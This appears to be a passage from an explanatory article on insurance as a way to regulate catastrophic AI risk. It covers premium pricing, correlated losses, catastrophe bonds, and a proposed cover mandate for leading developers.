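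The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect developers' premiums to depend heavily on easily checked characteristics, such as a company's size and the industries it sells to. A premium based on revenue would share the main fault of a revenue tax, because it would charge nothing for a dangerous model that has no customers yet.

Trout accepts that crude premiums would do little to encourage safeguards, but thinks they could still discourage developers from doing too much of a risky activity. Similarly, a tax on cloth would lead the dye works to produce less but would not encourage it to install a filter.

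Insurers can also require precautions without knowing exactly how much risk each one removes. Many cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that do not use two-factor authentication for employee logins. An AI insurer could insist on secured model weights or outside testing, though checking compliance would be harder. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification that would let underwriters control risk as well as price it.

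### Whether a market can find the price

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on long-standing criteria for what insurers can cover. Losses should happen by chance, the largest possible loss should be limited, and the premium should be acceptable to both sides. A chatbot's mistakes fit these criteria fairly well, but a catastrophe caused by a widely used model does not, partly because so many customers could claim at once.

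Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss this year. The table compares losses that strike companies separately with one failure that strikes them all. It assumes that capital costs the insurer 8% a year, and that the insurer prepares for losses three standard deviations above the average in the first case and for the shared failure in the second.

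| | Separate losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of the extra capital | $2.4 million | $792 million |
| Premium per company, before expenses | $10,240 | $89,200 |

The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the premium is almost nine times as high for the shared failure, so a regulator who used the premium to measure danger would be badly misled. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but that it cannot price thousands of simultaneous claims from the failure of one AI model. The American property and casualty industry has about $1.1 trillion of capital, enough to cover 22% of Ball's $5 trillion loss.

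Insurers' record on catastrophes is mixed. Life insurers planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered business interruption took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the premium for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold relative to its cover. Trout concludes that insurers can miss some dangers completely but price those they have thought about, which include AI catastrophe, reasonably well even with poor data.

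Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are sceptical of insurance as a form of regulation, argue that competition discourages insurers from paying for research that makes their customers safer, because a rival that paid nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. Insurers may also underprice risks to win business, or help customers avoid blame instead of preventing harm. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can do better.

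Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how a developer would pay interest to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI disaster happened. Regulators could require developers to issue such bonds. The interest would give a public price for the risk that moved as opinions changed, but it would include payment for uncertainty as well as expected losses. It would also leave out disasters so severe that investors would not expect to be able to collect or spend their money.

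### A narrow mandate

Trout would require only the few leading AI developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that none of them owns alone. He rejects a broader requirement that many AI companies buy, say, $100 million of cover, because the usual exclusions would leave out catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries that have no reason to challenge them.

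Trout expects the private market to fail much beyond $500 million. Developers could then form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own jointly, or the government could force insurers to form a pool. Either would probably have a monopoly, so it could invest in safety without rivals sharing the benefit. A mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers. He works for a company in the AI insurance business, but the company did not fund the study.

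Large developers could afford a $2 billion policy, which would cost $200 million a year at 10% of the limit. It is less clear whether the premium would make them safer. For a disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance, the expected covered loss is $200,000. In Baker's model, the first dollar of safety spending would reduce that loss by about two cents, so expected losses alone would give the developer no reason to spend anything on safety.

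A discount on the loading could be worth much more. If the insurer took 10% off the premium for good safeguards, the developer would save $20 million a year, enough in Baker's model to pay for a tenfold cut in risk. But the insurer would have no claims from which to calculate that discount, so it would have to judge the safeguards itself, much as a government assessor would under a tax on estimated risk.
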